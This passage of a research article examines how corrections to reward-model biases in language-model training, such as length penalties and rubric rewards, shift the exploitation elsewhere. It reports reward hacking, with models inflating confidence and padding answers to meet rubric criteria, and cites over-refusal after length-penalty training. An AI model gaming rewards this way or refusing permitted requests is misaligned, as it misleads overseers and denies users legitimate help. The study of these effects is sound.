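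Because these effects depend on the base policy, a benchmark of fixed answers can't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four base policies and applying the same reward, correction and benchmark to each. The benchmark scores are the same in all four cases, but after training the correction raises true quality in two and lowers it in the other two. In one case from each pair, it also shifts another unwanted feature. Measuring quality and the other features after training distinguishes all four cases.

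They also tested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. For the five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, where selection takes place, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On the mathematics questions, the accuracy of the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

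### A length penalty and factual accuracy

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects after training. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B, using GRPO and subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each of three values of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
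| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, the model became much less accurate on trivia questions and slightly more confident. The gap between its confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Their results are better evidence that the penalty did damage than that confidence was the cause. They did not test whether the reward model scored the trained model's confident answers higher.

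The larger penalty overcorrected the drift, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The smaller penalty brought length almost back to its starting point, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The harm may therefore come from overcorrection rather than from correcting length itself. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have limited how much they grew without a penalty. The experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

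Sycophancy did not change clearly in this experiment, although Lamparth and colleagues had some reason to expect a change. Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favor endorsement. However, the training experiment measured only whether the model abandoned correct answers, which is different from endorsing someone's conduct.

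Other evidence is sparse. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a length penalty became overly cautious and refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections. They found that no study measured enough other features after training to rule out displacement, and none measured the trained model's confidence. Displacement is plausible and has some experimental support, but nobody knows how common it is.

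### Rubrics make the list explicit

Some developers now replace the learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. This is much closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy than a learned reward model is, because the designer writes down what counts.

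*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how training on rubrics affects qualities that the rubrics give little weight. Lamparth and colleagues report that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required a response to include something, and that longer responses met more of these criteria. On a seven-point scale, judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but lower on factual correctness, concision, relevance and overall quality. This resembles the pattern in Theorem 1, with gains in what the rubric mostly counts and losses elsewhere. But the result comes from a single training run, and a rubric can include some criteria about facts, so factual correctness may not have been an omitted attribute.

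The judge can also misapply criteria that are on the list. The same experiments compared a weak training judge with a panel of three stronger models. Of the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met, the share that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. In one kind of error, the training judge gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion.

A stronger judge can reduce grading errors but can't add criteria missing from the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* describes a check every 20 training steps, in which the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts. Because both use the same rubric, their disagreement can reveal credit given wrongly but not an attribute the rubric omits.

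### Updating the reward in practice

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy also involves repeated checks, but it requires knowledge of true utility that developers usually lack. In practice, developers correct whichever bias they have noticed. During these corrections, the KL penalty limits how far the model moves overall but doesn't hold any particular attribute fixed.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions dynamic rubrics, whose criteria can change, as one way to reduce reward hacking, but notes that such methods do not themselves detect it. Changing the criteria is close to updating the proxy, so someone still has to find out what the current criteria miss.

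Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two base policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Best-of-N checks would take fairly little compute, but a developer who measured only those four properties could miss an increase in refusals like the one Miao and colleagues described.
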